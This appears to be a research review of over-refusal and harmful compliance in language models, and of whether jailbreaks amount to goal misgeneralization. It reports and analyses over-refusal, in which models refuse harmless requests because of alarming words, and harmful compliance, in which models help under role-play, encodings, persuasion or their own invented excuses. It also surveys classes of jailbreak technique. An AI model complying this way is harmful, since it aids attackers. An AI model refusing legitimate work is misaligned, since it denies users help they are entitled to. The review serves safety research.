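To test whether individual words triggered refusals, the researchers marked the likely triggers in each standalone question and used attribution methods, which estimate how much each word influences a response. They then told four Llama models to ignore the trigger words, rephrased the questions, or reduced the models' attention to those words. Compliance with safe questions rose substantially, which is causal evidence that the words contributed to refusals. The researchers warn that these changes may also weaken protection against harmful requests.

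Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied whether models respond consistently to paraphrases. They took 2,000 requests from existing over-refusal tests and generated five rewordings of each, automatically checking them for similar meaning and moderate risk. They gave the resulting 10,000 or so requests to nine models, along with a safety instruction. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the requests, OpenAI's o3 refused 8.15% and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9%.

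For every refused request, the researchers found the five most similar requests that the model had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused request and the accepted ones, using its representations of the words and how predictable the text was to the model. Refusals with an average score of at least 0.75 counted as confused. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the requests, but 41% of Mistral's refusals were confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

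Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model can refuse often but consistently, or rarely but erratically, but their score is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. It rises when a model processes two requests more differently, and half of its weight comes from predictability, so a high score may mean that the requests were less alike than they seemed. Among close paraphrases that used different words, Mistral 7B refused about 18 of 183 with risky-looking wording and 11 of 171 with safer wording. This is the direction we would expect if surface cues influenced refusals, but the difference is too small to establish much.

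Mentioning a particular group can also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless requests that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama 3.1 also gave harmful answers to 0.19% of toxic requests about Jewish people, one of its higher rates for any group, so its extra caution about the subject did not make it unusually safe there.

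### Training with harmless lookalikes

If models refuse because of surface features, training data that break the link between those features and harm should help. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They tried each of 5,000 jailbreaks 64 times on each model and kept those that worked on some attempts but not all. They then trained each model to answer these jailbreaks with its own safe responses, one per jailbreak, starting with the jailbreaks that had worked most often.

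In another version, they alternated these jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, which used the same kind of role-play or hypothetical setting. The training response to each lookalike was one of the model's own helpful answers. In the last column of the table below, which is calculated from the published rates, every failed jailbreak counts as a refusal.

| Model and training | Jailbreaks that worked | Lookalikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused | Separation |
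|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| 8B, hardest jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| 8B, hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 1.9 |
| 3B, hardest jailbreaks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% | 1.0 |
| 3B, hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% | 1.4 |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the models refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. They also refused more plain requests, which did not look like jailbreaks. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless requests barely changed how often the models refused plain requests, so the jailbreak data caused the increase. This is direct evidence that refusal training can generalize too far.

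Jailbreak training made the models more cautious, and it also roughly halved their separation, or ability to tell jailbreaks from lookalikes. Adding lookalikes restored about two-thirds of the lost separation in the 8B model but less than half in the 3B model. Choosing jailbreaks at random rather than the hardest ones gave the 8B model a separation of 1.9, with 7.9% of jailbreaks working and 30.0% of lookalikes refused. Across both models, adding lookalikes cut refusals of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks by about a third when training used the hardest jailbreaks and by roughly half when it used random ones. Every version trained with lookalikes still refused more of those requests than the original model did.

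### Both errors in recent models

Developers now often report the two errors side by side. The table below shows results from Anthropic's tests of plain, single-message requests. The harmless response rate is the share of forbidden requests to which the model gave no harmful answer.

| Claude model | Harmless response rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
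| Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The harmless response rate for Opus 4.1 comes from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The other figures in the first two rows come from *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card. The figures in the last two rows come from *Section 8*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed its test categories over time, so comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is safer than comparing all four rows.

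Opus 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers than Opus 4.1 but refused more harmless requests, mainly on subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Mythos Preview did the reverse relative to the older model it was compared with. The newer model in each pair also had a separation about 0.4 higher, which a change of threshold alone would not explain. This estimate is rough because, with error rates this low, a few responses can change it a lot.

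Mythos Preview gave more harmful answers than Opus 4.6 almost entirely because of requests about illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. The two models performed about equally well on other harmful requests. An overall failure rate can therefore suggest a general loss of caution when a model has a serious gap in one subject.

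Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It reported that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is clearly better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 at both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as a "Pareto improvement", meaning a gain on one measure without making the other worse. OpenAI used deliberately difficult conversations and switched off external safeguards, so the results concern the model itself but do not represent error rates in ordinary use. On a separate set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests,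 compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Harmful compliance and over-refusal have therefore both fallen in some new models, but not in all. The companies ran these tests themselves and scored them against their own policies, and the results depend heavily on the test set. Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of harmless requests in the table above, but only 0.04% of those that came with rich context, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Still, the improvements on both errors are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

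Developers can still adjust a finished model's refusal threshold. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI expects more of this group's requests to be harmful, so the same rate of needless refusals does less harm overall, even if the model is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

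### Safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI switched from having its models either refuse or comply to having them give whatever help is safe, an approach it calls safe completions. This changed what its developers count as an error. Partial help has the clearest advantage when a request has more than one plausible purpose. Cui and colleagues cite an OpenAI example in which a small shop owner asks which common shoplifting methods to look out for. The would-be thief in the InstructGPT example could have claimed to own a shop too. A model that can only refuse or comply fully has to guess who is asking. Explaining what suspicious behavior looks like and how to protect stock helps an honest owner while giving a thief little of use.

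A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal without making the model any better at detecting bad intentions. It works less well when the useful part of an answer is also the dangerous part, because the model then has to withhold so much that a legitimate user may find the response no better than a refusal.

OpenAI's main measure for Astra is the safe completion rate, the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. A flat refusal and a careful partial answer can both count as successes, so this rate does not show how often a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately and also looks for excessive or judgmental caveats. XSTest's annotators counted a response that only suggested alternatives as a full refusal. A model trained to give safe completions could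 therefore score worse on XSTest for redirecting a harmless request, even if the response was useful.

### When reviewers disagree

Both error rates depend on someone deciding which requests are harmful. XSTest avoids much of this difficulty by using clear cases. OR-Bench covers requests nearer the boundary and uses votes from language models to decide which are harmless. It rejected Claude 3 Opus as a voter because that model was too conservative and agreed less often with the others. A different group of voters would have produced a somewhat different set of "harmless" requests.

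Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of labeling mistakes. Their voting models accepted 96% of safe requests and 16% of toxic ones. If 10% of the candidates were toxic, the voters would accept 864 safe requests and 16 toxic ones out of every 1,000 candidates, so 1.8% of the accepted requests would be toxic. A perfect model would refuse those and appear to over-refuse 1.8% of the time, more than several of the models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit did. Cui and colleagues say the real share of toxic candidates was below 10%. Mistakes could be more common in the hard set, since it consists of requests that several leading models refused.

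Some disagreements about whether a model should refuse come from different values, and better labeling would not remove them. Yuan and colleagues classified a question about the chemical composition of sarin gas as safe, and all four of their models answered it. Many chemistry textbooks would also include this information, but a cautious developer might prefer a refusal. If 60% of reviewers think a model should answer such a question and 40% think it should refuse, then 40% will mark even the more popular response as an error, and no training can bring the measured error rate for that question below that level.

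Reviewers also disagree about responses. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every response. The judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated across models and test sets (r = 0.990), but their harmful-compliance rates were much less correlated (r = 0.356). On toxic requests in a hate speech test, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses harmful, and the other rated 1.12% harmful. The judges disagreed mostly about indirect help and answers with disclaimers. Such disagreements may become more common as developers adopt safe completions, which often take these forms.

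Al Hasan and Biswas report that a human check of 50 disagreements between two judges supported one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Because the judges gave different labels in these cases, they could not both be right so often, so the check does little to settle which one to trust.

### One misplaced boundary or two faults

A model whose only fault was too much or too little caution would make one of the two errors often and the other rarely. Airavata often made both, and Qwen 2.5 7B rarely made either, so the level of caution cannot be the whole explanation. It does explain why changing the system prompt usually reduces one error and increases the other, and why all of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions had the same effect.

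Reliance on surface cues is a better candidate for a cause of both errors, as the example with "kill" shows. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a weak link between recognizing harm and acting on that recognition could be another.

The similarity between over-refusal and harmful compliance does not extend to requests in an unfamiliar form. Models help with some harmful requests because an encoding keeps them from recognizing the harm, but ordinary assistants show no obvious matching tendency to refuse harmless requests because of their form. They mostly refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, and few of the tests here showed them refusing a request merely because it was unusual. They usually help when nothing in a request resembles what they learned to refuse.

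Developers can train a model to refuse requests that look unfamiliar. After Gupta, Shah and Zhang trained models only on jailbreaks, the models refused most harmless requests that had an elaborate setting. Claude v1.3 failed to answer a harmless question under some role-play prompts, perhaps for a similar reason. Ordinary assistants seem to have learned to answer unfamiliar-looking requests instead, perhaps because far more of their training consists of helping.

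## Is either failure goal misgeneralization?

An assistant that answers unfamiliar requests by default, or one that refuses whatever looks alarming, may have learned the wrong goal. But goal misgeneralization also requires that the feedback was correct and that the model was capable of the intended behavior, and writers disagree about whether jailbreaks meet these conditions. Skeptics attribute jailbreaks to weak defenses against attack, false stories the model accepted, a change in the model's character, or bad feedback. Some also doubt that today's models have goals at all.

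### The argument that jailbreaks qualify

In February 2026, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argued for calling jailbreaks goal misgeneralization. It disputes the view that capable models will pick up decent values fairly easily because human values appear throughout their training text. The writer thinks it should have been especially easy for models to learn not to help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. The argument covers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, and runs roughly as follows.

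1. Developers trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it refuses those that resemble its training data. When someone makes the request in an unusual form, it helps.
2. The model knows the request is harmful, even while it is helping.
3. The feedback was clear, since no annotator marked a nerve-agent recipe as a good response.
4. Developers had strong commercial, regulatory and reputational reasons to stop jailbreaks, and they have been trying for years.
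5. The model therefore probably understood the intended rule but learned narrower substitutes for it, which work only on requests like those in training. This is goal misgeneralization.

The description of how jailbreaks work is accurate for most of them, but it leaves out models that answer plain harmful requests too.

The claim about knowledge holds for only some of the techniques the writer lists, which include role-play, translation, encodings and requests embedded in code. In the studies of internal states, the harm signal mostly survived role-play but disappeared when a request was hidden in code. Strictly, the label requires that someone could quickly tune the model to behave as intended, not that the model has this knowledge. Knowledge matters because it makes that condition easier to meet and shows that a model can have the relevant information without acting on it. Shah and colleagues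 imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book a user's dinners with friends at restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the assistant knows she would prefer a video call but books a restaurant anyway.

The claim about feedback is plausible for flagrant requests asked plainly. It is less certain for jailbreaks, because a reward model scores most of the responses in training. The definition concerns only how inputs used in training were scored. If a type of jailbreak never came up in training, the problem was missing feedback, and any scoring error the reward model would have made had no effect on the assistant. If the jailbreak did come up and the harmful answer scored higher than a refusal, the feedback was wrong, even if annotators would have preferred the refusal. Outsiders seldom know which of these happened.

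Jailbreaks have persisted even though companies have real incentives to prevent them. A New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review carried in May 2026 called the leading companies' guardrails "surprisingly easy to break". But companies also lose customers when their models refuse too much, and they can reduce the danger with external filters that don't change the model. Persistent failure suggests that the problem is hard. Spam has also persisted through decades of well-funded filtering, and people don't usually take this as evidence that spam filters have the wrong goals.

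The last step is the weakest, because a model can fail to learn one rule without competently pursuing another. To attribute a goal to the model, an observer has to name a task that it performs almost optimally. The writer mentions narrow substitutes but doesn't specify any. The obvious candidate is "do what the prompt asks", which fits the role-play tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, where models seldom refused, but fits GPT-4's results on encoded requests poorly, because GPT-4 refused most of them.

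Partial compliance does not rule out goal misgeneralization, however. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned no points. The researchers trained it in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, though less consistently than if shields were its only goal. Shah and colleagues place its goal partway between the intended one and a complete preference for shields. A model that answers some jailbreaks and refuses others could also have an in-between goal. But almost any mixed record will fit some in-between goal if the observer chooses the goal after seeing the record.

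### Is it only weak robustness?

An image classifier may mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and they do not usually attribute the error to a wrong goal. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking similarly, as "a failure of invariance". The harmful intent stays the same, but a superficial change to the prompt makes the model less likely to refuse.

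The LessWrong writer replies that this doesn't really fit models that seem to know the rule and break it. A better reply is that goal misgeneralization is by definition one kind of robustness failure, so a jailbreak can be both. In goal misgeneralization, unlike other robustness failures, the system remains coherent and competent, as a model does when it answers a role-play request in fluent, accurate detail.

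The objection is stronger when an attacker searches through many inputs. In the discussion below *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post about finding inputs that would make a model misbehave, one commenter argues that enough optimization can make any language model produce any text. The commenter cites an estimate that controlling the vector at a single input position is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If one bad input were proof of misalignment, every model would be misaligned and the word would be useless. A reply distinguishes what a model can be forced to do from what it is likely to do when nobody is attacking it.

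The label means little unless the "new setting" is a range of inputs that someone has described in advance, such as harmful requests in a role-play frame, rather than the one prompt in a thousand that happened to work. Some failures also occur without an attacker. Most of the unsafe tool calls that Gupta and colleagues recorded occurred without added pressure, and the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested generated their own justifications for complying.

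*A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* divides attacks differently, into cognition attacks and generalization attacks. Cognition attacks, such as optimized suffixes, exploit the way a particular model's circuits combine. Generalization attacks exploit something that training left open, such as what to do when a user claims to be acting under threat. Adding ordinary training data should steadily reduce generalization attacks, but its effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks but not generalization attacks.

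By this division, optimized suffixes are mainly a robustness problem, and persuasion is closer to what the LessWrong writer has in mind. Encodings are harder to place because the writer counts them as cognition attacks, whereas Wei and colleagues attribute their success to a gap in refusal training. The two views imply different results from adding many encoded requests to the training data.

### Was the model deceived?

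A person who does something terrible because of a convincing lie may still have good values. One commenter on the LessWrong post cites *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a child destroys a planet believing he is playing a simulation. Another argues that many jailbreaks work this way. The user tells a story that would justify helping if it were true, and the model cannot check it. On this view, the assistant is gullible but has sound moral judgment. The second commenter adds that such stories could work only on a model that had absorbed some moral system, because otherwise a justification would make no difference.

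Others reply that jailbreaks do not generally make a model believe anything false. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues support each side, depending on the jailbreak. Persuasion often hid the harm from the model, while optimized suffixes, which contain no story, left the harm signal almost intact.

Self-jailbreaking fits the deception account poorly, because no user told the model anything untrue. The model invented an excuse itself and then acted on it.

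Deception doesn't always excuse the failure, either. A developer may intend the model to refuse a nerve-agent recipe whatever the user says, because the recipe would be dangerous if the user's story were false, and the model can't tell whether it is. A model that accepts the story and gives the recipe has broken the intended rule, even if its reasoning would be decent if people told the truth. Deception is a better excuse when the developer would want the model to answer if the user's story were true.

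The commenter's evidence for an absorbed moral system is suggestive but incomplete. The commenter also notes that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak often makes it much less effective, so the story can't be the only reason it works. Researchers could compare stories that would justify the request with equally long and emotional ones that would not. If both kinds worked equally well, that would suggest the moral content contributes little to the jailbreak's success.

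### Did another persona answer?

The same commenter has a more basic objection. A language model can simulate many characters, and only a character has anything like preferences, so asking whether the whole model is aligned would be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, a role-play jailbreak replaces the helpful, honest and harmless assistant with a different character and leaves the assistant's own goals unchanged.

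The LessWrong writer accepts much of this but replies that the whole system has to be safe, so developers must both give the assistant good values and keep it in charge when users push against it. The writer takes jailbreaks as strong evidence that keeping the assistant in charge is difficult and as weaker evidence about its values, although some jailbreaks work without any change of persona. The commenter agrees that current assistants are not dominant enough.

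Some evidence suggests that models contain something like personas. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned a model on bad advice and found that this weakened internal features related to helpful-assistant personas. Experiments linked these features causally to aligned behavior. The same training strengthened other features, which earlier work had linked to misaligned behavior. These results concern fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when a user sets up a role-play.

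A persona that answers harmful questions need not be malicious either, and may simply be compliant. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx points out that studies of jailbreaking test models on harmful requests, while studies of emergent misalignment look for harmful responses to innocent ones.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built small models that could act as different characters. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on sample answers from "Alice", who answers multiple-choice questions marked A and refuses those marked B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. The tuned model acted as each of them about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions marked A, after which the model almost always acted as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked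 A and fell from 40% to zero on those marked B, although the questions were otherwise identical. Training had mostly changed which character the model acted as, without removing its ability to answer.

Their mathematical version describes a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, or ways of responding:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when training changes only the weight given to each policy, the weight of any policy with less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight increases its lead.

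This creates a problem for refusal training. Suppose a model starts with three policies, and a developer rewards it for refusing harmful requests but includes only plain ones in training.

| Policy | Starting weight | Weight when the model refuses 99% of plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests in any form | 10% | 4% |
| Refuses plain ones, helps in role-play | 30% | 95% |
| Always helps | 60% | 1% |

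The last column follows from their equations for gradual training. Refusals of plain requests rise from 40% to 99%, while refusals of role-play requests fall from 10% to 4%, even though every reward was correct. The starting weights are invented, and real training also changes the policies themselves. But the example shows that the persona account is compatible with goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues attribute goals to the whole trained system based on its behavior, so the number of characters it contains doesn't matter.

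### When the objective rewards the answer

If the training feedback favored harmful help, the failure is specification gaming, as it may have been for InstructGPT. Developers have since trained their models to refuse, so this explanation is less likely for plain harmful requests. Whether it applies to jailbreaks depends on which theory of why they work is correct.

Under mismatched generalization, the feedback was correct on the cases it covered but fit more than one rule, which is how Shah and colleagues distinguish misgeneralization from specification gaming. Under competing objectives, answering may be the best response by the developer's own objective. If so, a model that answers has learned what the objective rewarded, and the fault is at least partly in the specification.

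In the log-odds formula, if the reward term is too small to outweigh the reference model's preference for answering, the optimum is to answer, and the developer has set the reward too low or the penalty too high. If the term is large enough and the trained model still answers, training did not reach the optimum on that prompt, and the model has failed to generalize.

However, developers have other reasons for the penalty, and they may knowingly accept some unwanted effect on refusals when they set it. Calling the result "specification gaming" can therefore suggest more of an oversight than there was.

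An experiment with agents gives some evidence that helpfulness does not always override refusal when a model has been trained for both. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained three models for safety and then for helpfulness. The models kept 94% of their safety gains when the helpfulness training was at its default strength, and 90% at a higher strength. The result concerns successive stages of training, however, and a prompt that puts the two aims in conflict could still cause helpfulness to override refusal.

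### Are models consistent enough to have goals?

The LessWrong post cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for its argument that current training methods will produce AI systems with goals nobody intended. But in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares are reluctant to infer goals from jailbreaks. They guess that a jailbreak changes the character a model plays but not its underlying drive to play characters. They also doubt that it quite made sense, in mid-2025, to speak of a model's preferences, and suggest that something like a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drives its behavior.

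*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes models that still refused some requests and had incoherent characters after being trained to help unconditionally. This is some evidence that ordinary assistants have not become unconditional helpers by accident, since even training directly for that does not reliably make a model help consistently.

Shah and colleagues avoid the objection by defining a goal relative to a setting, so one model can have different goals in different settings and still qualify. But the label then predicts little about how the model will behave in a new setting. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion that requires planning, which the jailbreak experiments do not show.

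In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith points out that human behavior also comes from a complicated mix of mechanisms. He thinks the overall pattern of behavior matters more than the mechanisms behind it. He also argues that people who treat bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behavior there as evidence that it is easier. Image classifiers have adversarial examples that would not fool a person, yet many are reliable enough to use.

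This is a fair criticism of the LessWrong argument. Some base models began refusing harmful requests after instruction training on mathematics alone, roughly as a believer in alignment by default would have predicted. A full count would include such cases along with jailbreaks. Carlsmith's standard of being good enough in practice is harder to apply when people are searching for failures, because errors that would otherwise be rare no longer are. He himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on powerful AI systems with alien motives.

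### Five failures against the criteria

The table applies the definition to five kinds of failure. "Able to do as intended" means a little tuning or a better prompt would probably be enough to get the intended behavior.

| Failure | Was the feedback correct? | Able to do as intended? | Goal that fits the behavior | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak | Partly, since the objective also rewards what the jailbreak exploits | Yes | Follow the prompt's instructions | Partly specification gaming |
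| Disguised request, harm unrecognized | Probably, but it left out the disguise | Doubtful | Answer as usual | Capability misgeneralization |
| Role-play jailbreak, harm recognized | Probably, if training included little role-play | Yes | Do what the scene calls for | Goal misgeneralization |
| Plain harmful compliance | Often unknown | Usually | Answer the question | Undetermined |
| Over-refusal | Yes, if raters would have preferred help | Usually | Refuse what looks alarming | Goal misgeneralization, in a weak sense |

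Answering a disguised request can count as a capability failure even though the model is still able to answer. Shah and colleagues also count a failure as one of capability when the system could not have pursued the intended goal, and a model that can't tell what a piece of code is for can't refuse because of its purpose. If a few examples were enough to make the model check the purpose, the case would be closer to goal misgeneralization.

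Complying with a role-play request that the model recognizes as harmful best meets the conditions for goal misgeneralization. Chowdhury and colleagues restored every refusal by adding back the missing signal at the start of the answer, so the models could evidently still refuse during the role-play. This intervention is more intrusive than a better prompt or a little fine-tuning, but the success of consistency training on other jailbreaks suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would work too. How developers scored role-play in training remains uncertain. Role-play jailbreaks can also be competing-objectives jailbreaks, and the reservation about specification then applies to them too.

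Plain harmful compliance can be the hardest to classify. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that the official instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests. The cause is difficult to establish because the model's makers have not published their alignment data and methods. The model may have had little refusal training, in which case no intended behavior failed to generalize. The definition also requires good behavior in the training setting, and refusal training mostly covers plain requests, so a model that complies with them may not meet the definition. A high compliance rate is also not enough to identify the cause. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compare three ways of making a model unsafe and find that the resulting models can differ in how they fail internally.

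### Refusing what looks alarming

Shah and colleagues discuss image classifiers from earlier research that rely on spurious correlations, or misleading cues. One system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another predicted pneumonia partly from the hospital where the X-ray was taken. A third, whose training photographs showed wolves only in snow, labeled any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues say these systems can be seen as having misgeneralized goals, such as detecting rulers or snow.

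By that standard, refusing whatever looks alarming can be a goal too. Gupta, Shah and Zhang came close to producing models with this goal when they trained them only on jailbreaks, since the models then refused most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The goal does not fit GPT-4, which answered most of XSTest's alarming-sounding questions. GPT-4 may give some weight to alarming words, but it does not pursue this goal anywhere near optimally.

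Even where over-refusal fits the description of goal misgeneralization, the word "goal" adds little. Saying that a model refuses because of alarming words predicts the same behavior as saying its goal is to refuse requests with alarming words, and it is simpler. "Spurious cue" is therefore the more informative name for most over-refusal. A goal is more useful for describing the agent that followed a bad guide, because the agent steered around obstacles to do so, and treating it as having an aim helps predict how it would handle a new obstacle. A refusal is a single easy step, but helping with a harmful request can take many steps and considerable skill, so describing that behavior in terms of goals is more useful.

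Whether over-refusal is misgeneralization of any kind depends on the feedback. If raters would have preferred help to a refusal, the reverse of the question about InstructGPT's labelers, then a model that refuses anyway has misgeneralized. Nearly anyone asked which response was better overall would choose an answer about stopping a Python process over a refusal.

But developers have often asked raters to judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness. A rater judging only harmlessness has no reason to penalize a refusal, and may choose it whenever a request sounds at all risky. A model trained heavily on such judgments refuses because the feedback favored refusing. OpenAI's early instruction to put helpfulness first may similarly have led to harmful compliance because the feedback favored complying.

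The over-refusal that Gupta, Shah and Zhang produced is more clearly misgeneralization, because their training examples were correct but incomplete. To tell whether over-refusal in commercial models is also misgeneralization, outsiders would have to know what the raters saw and what question they were answering.

### What depends on the label

As Ngo and colleagues warned, greater capability may fix one kind of failure and worsen another. A model that missed the harm in a coded request should improve as it gets better at understanding such requests. But if it recognizes the harm and helps anyway, better understanding may only make its help more useful to the attacker. Over-refusal has elements of both kinds of failure. A more capable model should be better at recognizing that a question about a video game is harmless, but Llama 2 mostly recognized this and refused anyway.

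The label also affects what a developer should change. If the feedback was correct but left gaps, the natural remedy is more varied data. Shah and colleagues give an encouraging example from a video game. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level learned to run to the end, and it typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. After training in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level, the agent could collect coins anywhere. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* applies a similar remedy to jailbreaks, training on 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions. However, it is hard to know beforehand which kinds of variety will matter.

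If the feedback favored the wrong response, the developer has to change the feedback first. OpenAI reports some success with its own method of rewarding broadly beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. It says the improvements carried over to tasks and kinds of grading not used in training, even when the training covered a single domain, and that the models became harder to steer towards harm with adversarial prompts.

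If a model recognizes harm but doesn't act on it, training it to act on that recognition may work better than teaching it more about harm. Yong and Bach's 50 added safety-reasoning examples are the clearest case. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about systems that "know" their behavior is not what people intended. They are mainly concerned with deception, but tools that read a model's internal states could in principle also detect when a jailbroken assistant recognizes harm and complies anyway, and developers could train against this.

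A remedy for one error can cause the other. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several rules that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the rules conflict. They warn that requiring every rule to agree can be too cautious. An assistant that helped only when every plausible rule allowed it would resist more jailbreaks, but it would also refuse the user who wants to kill a Python process.
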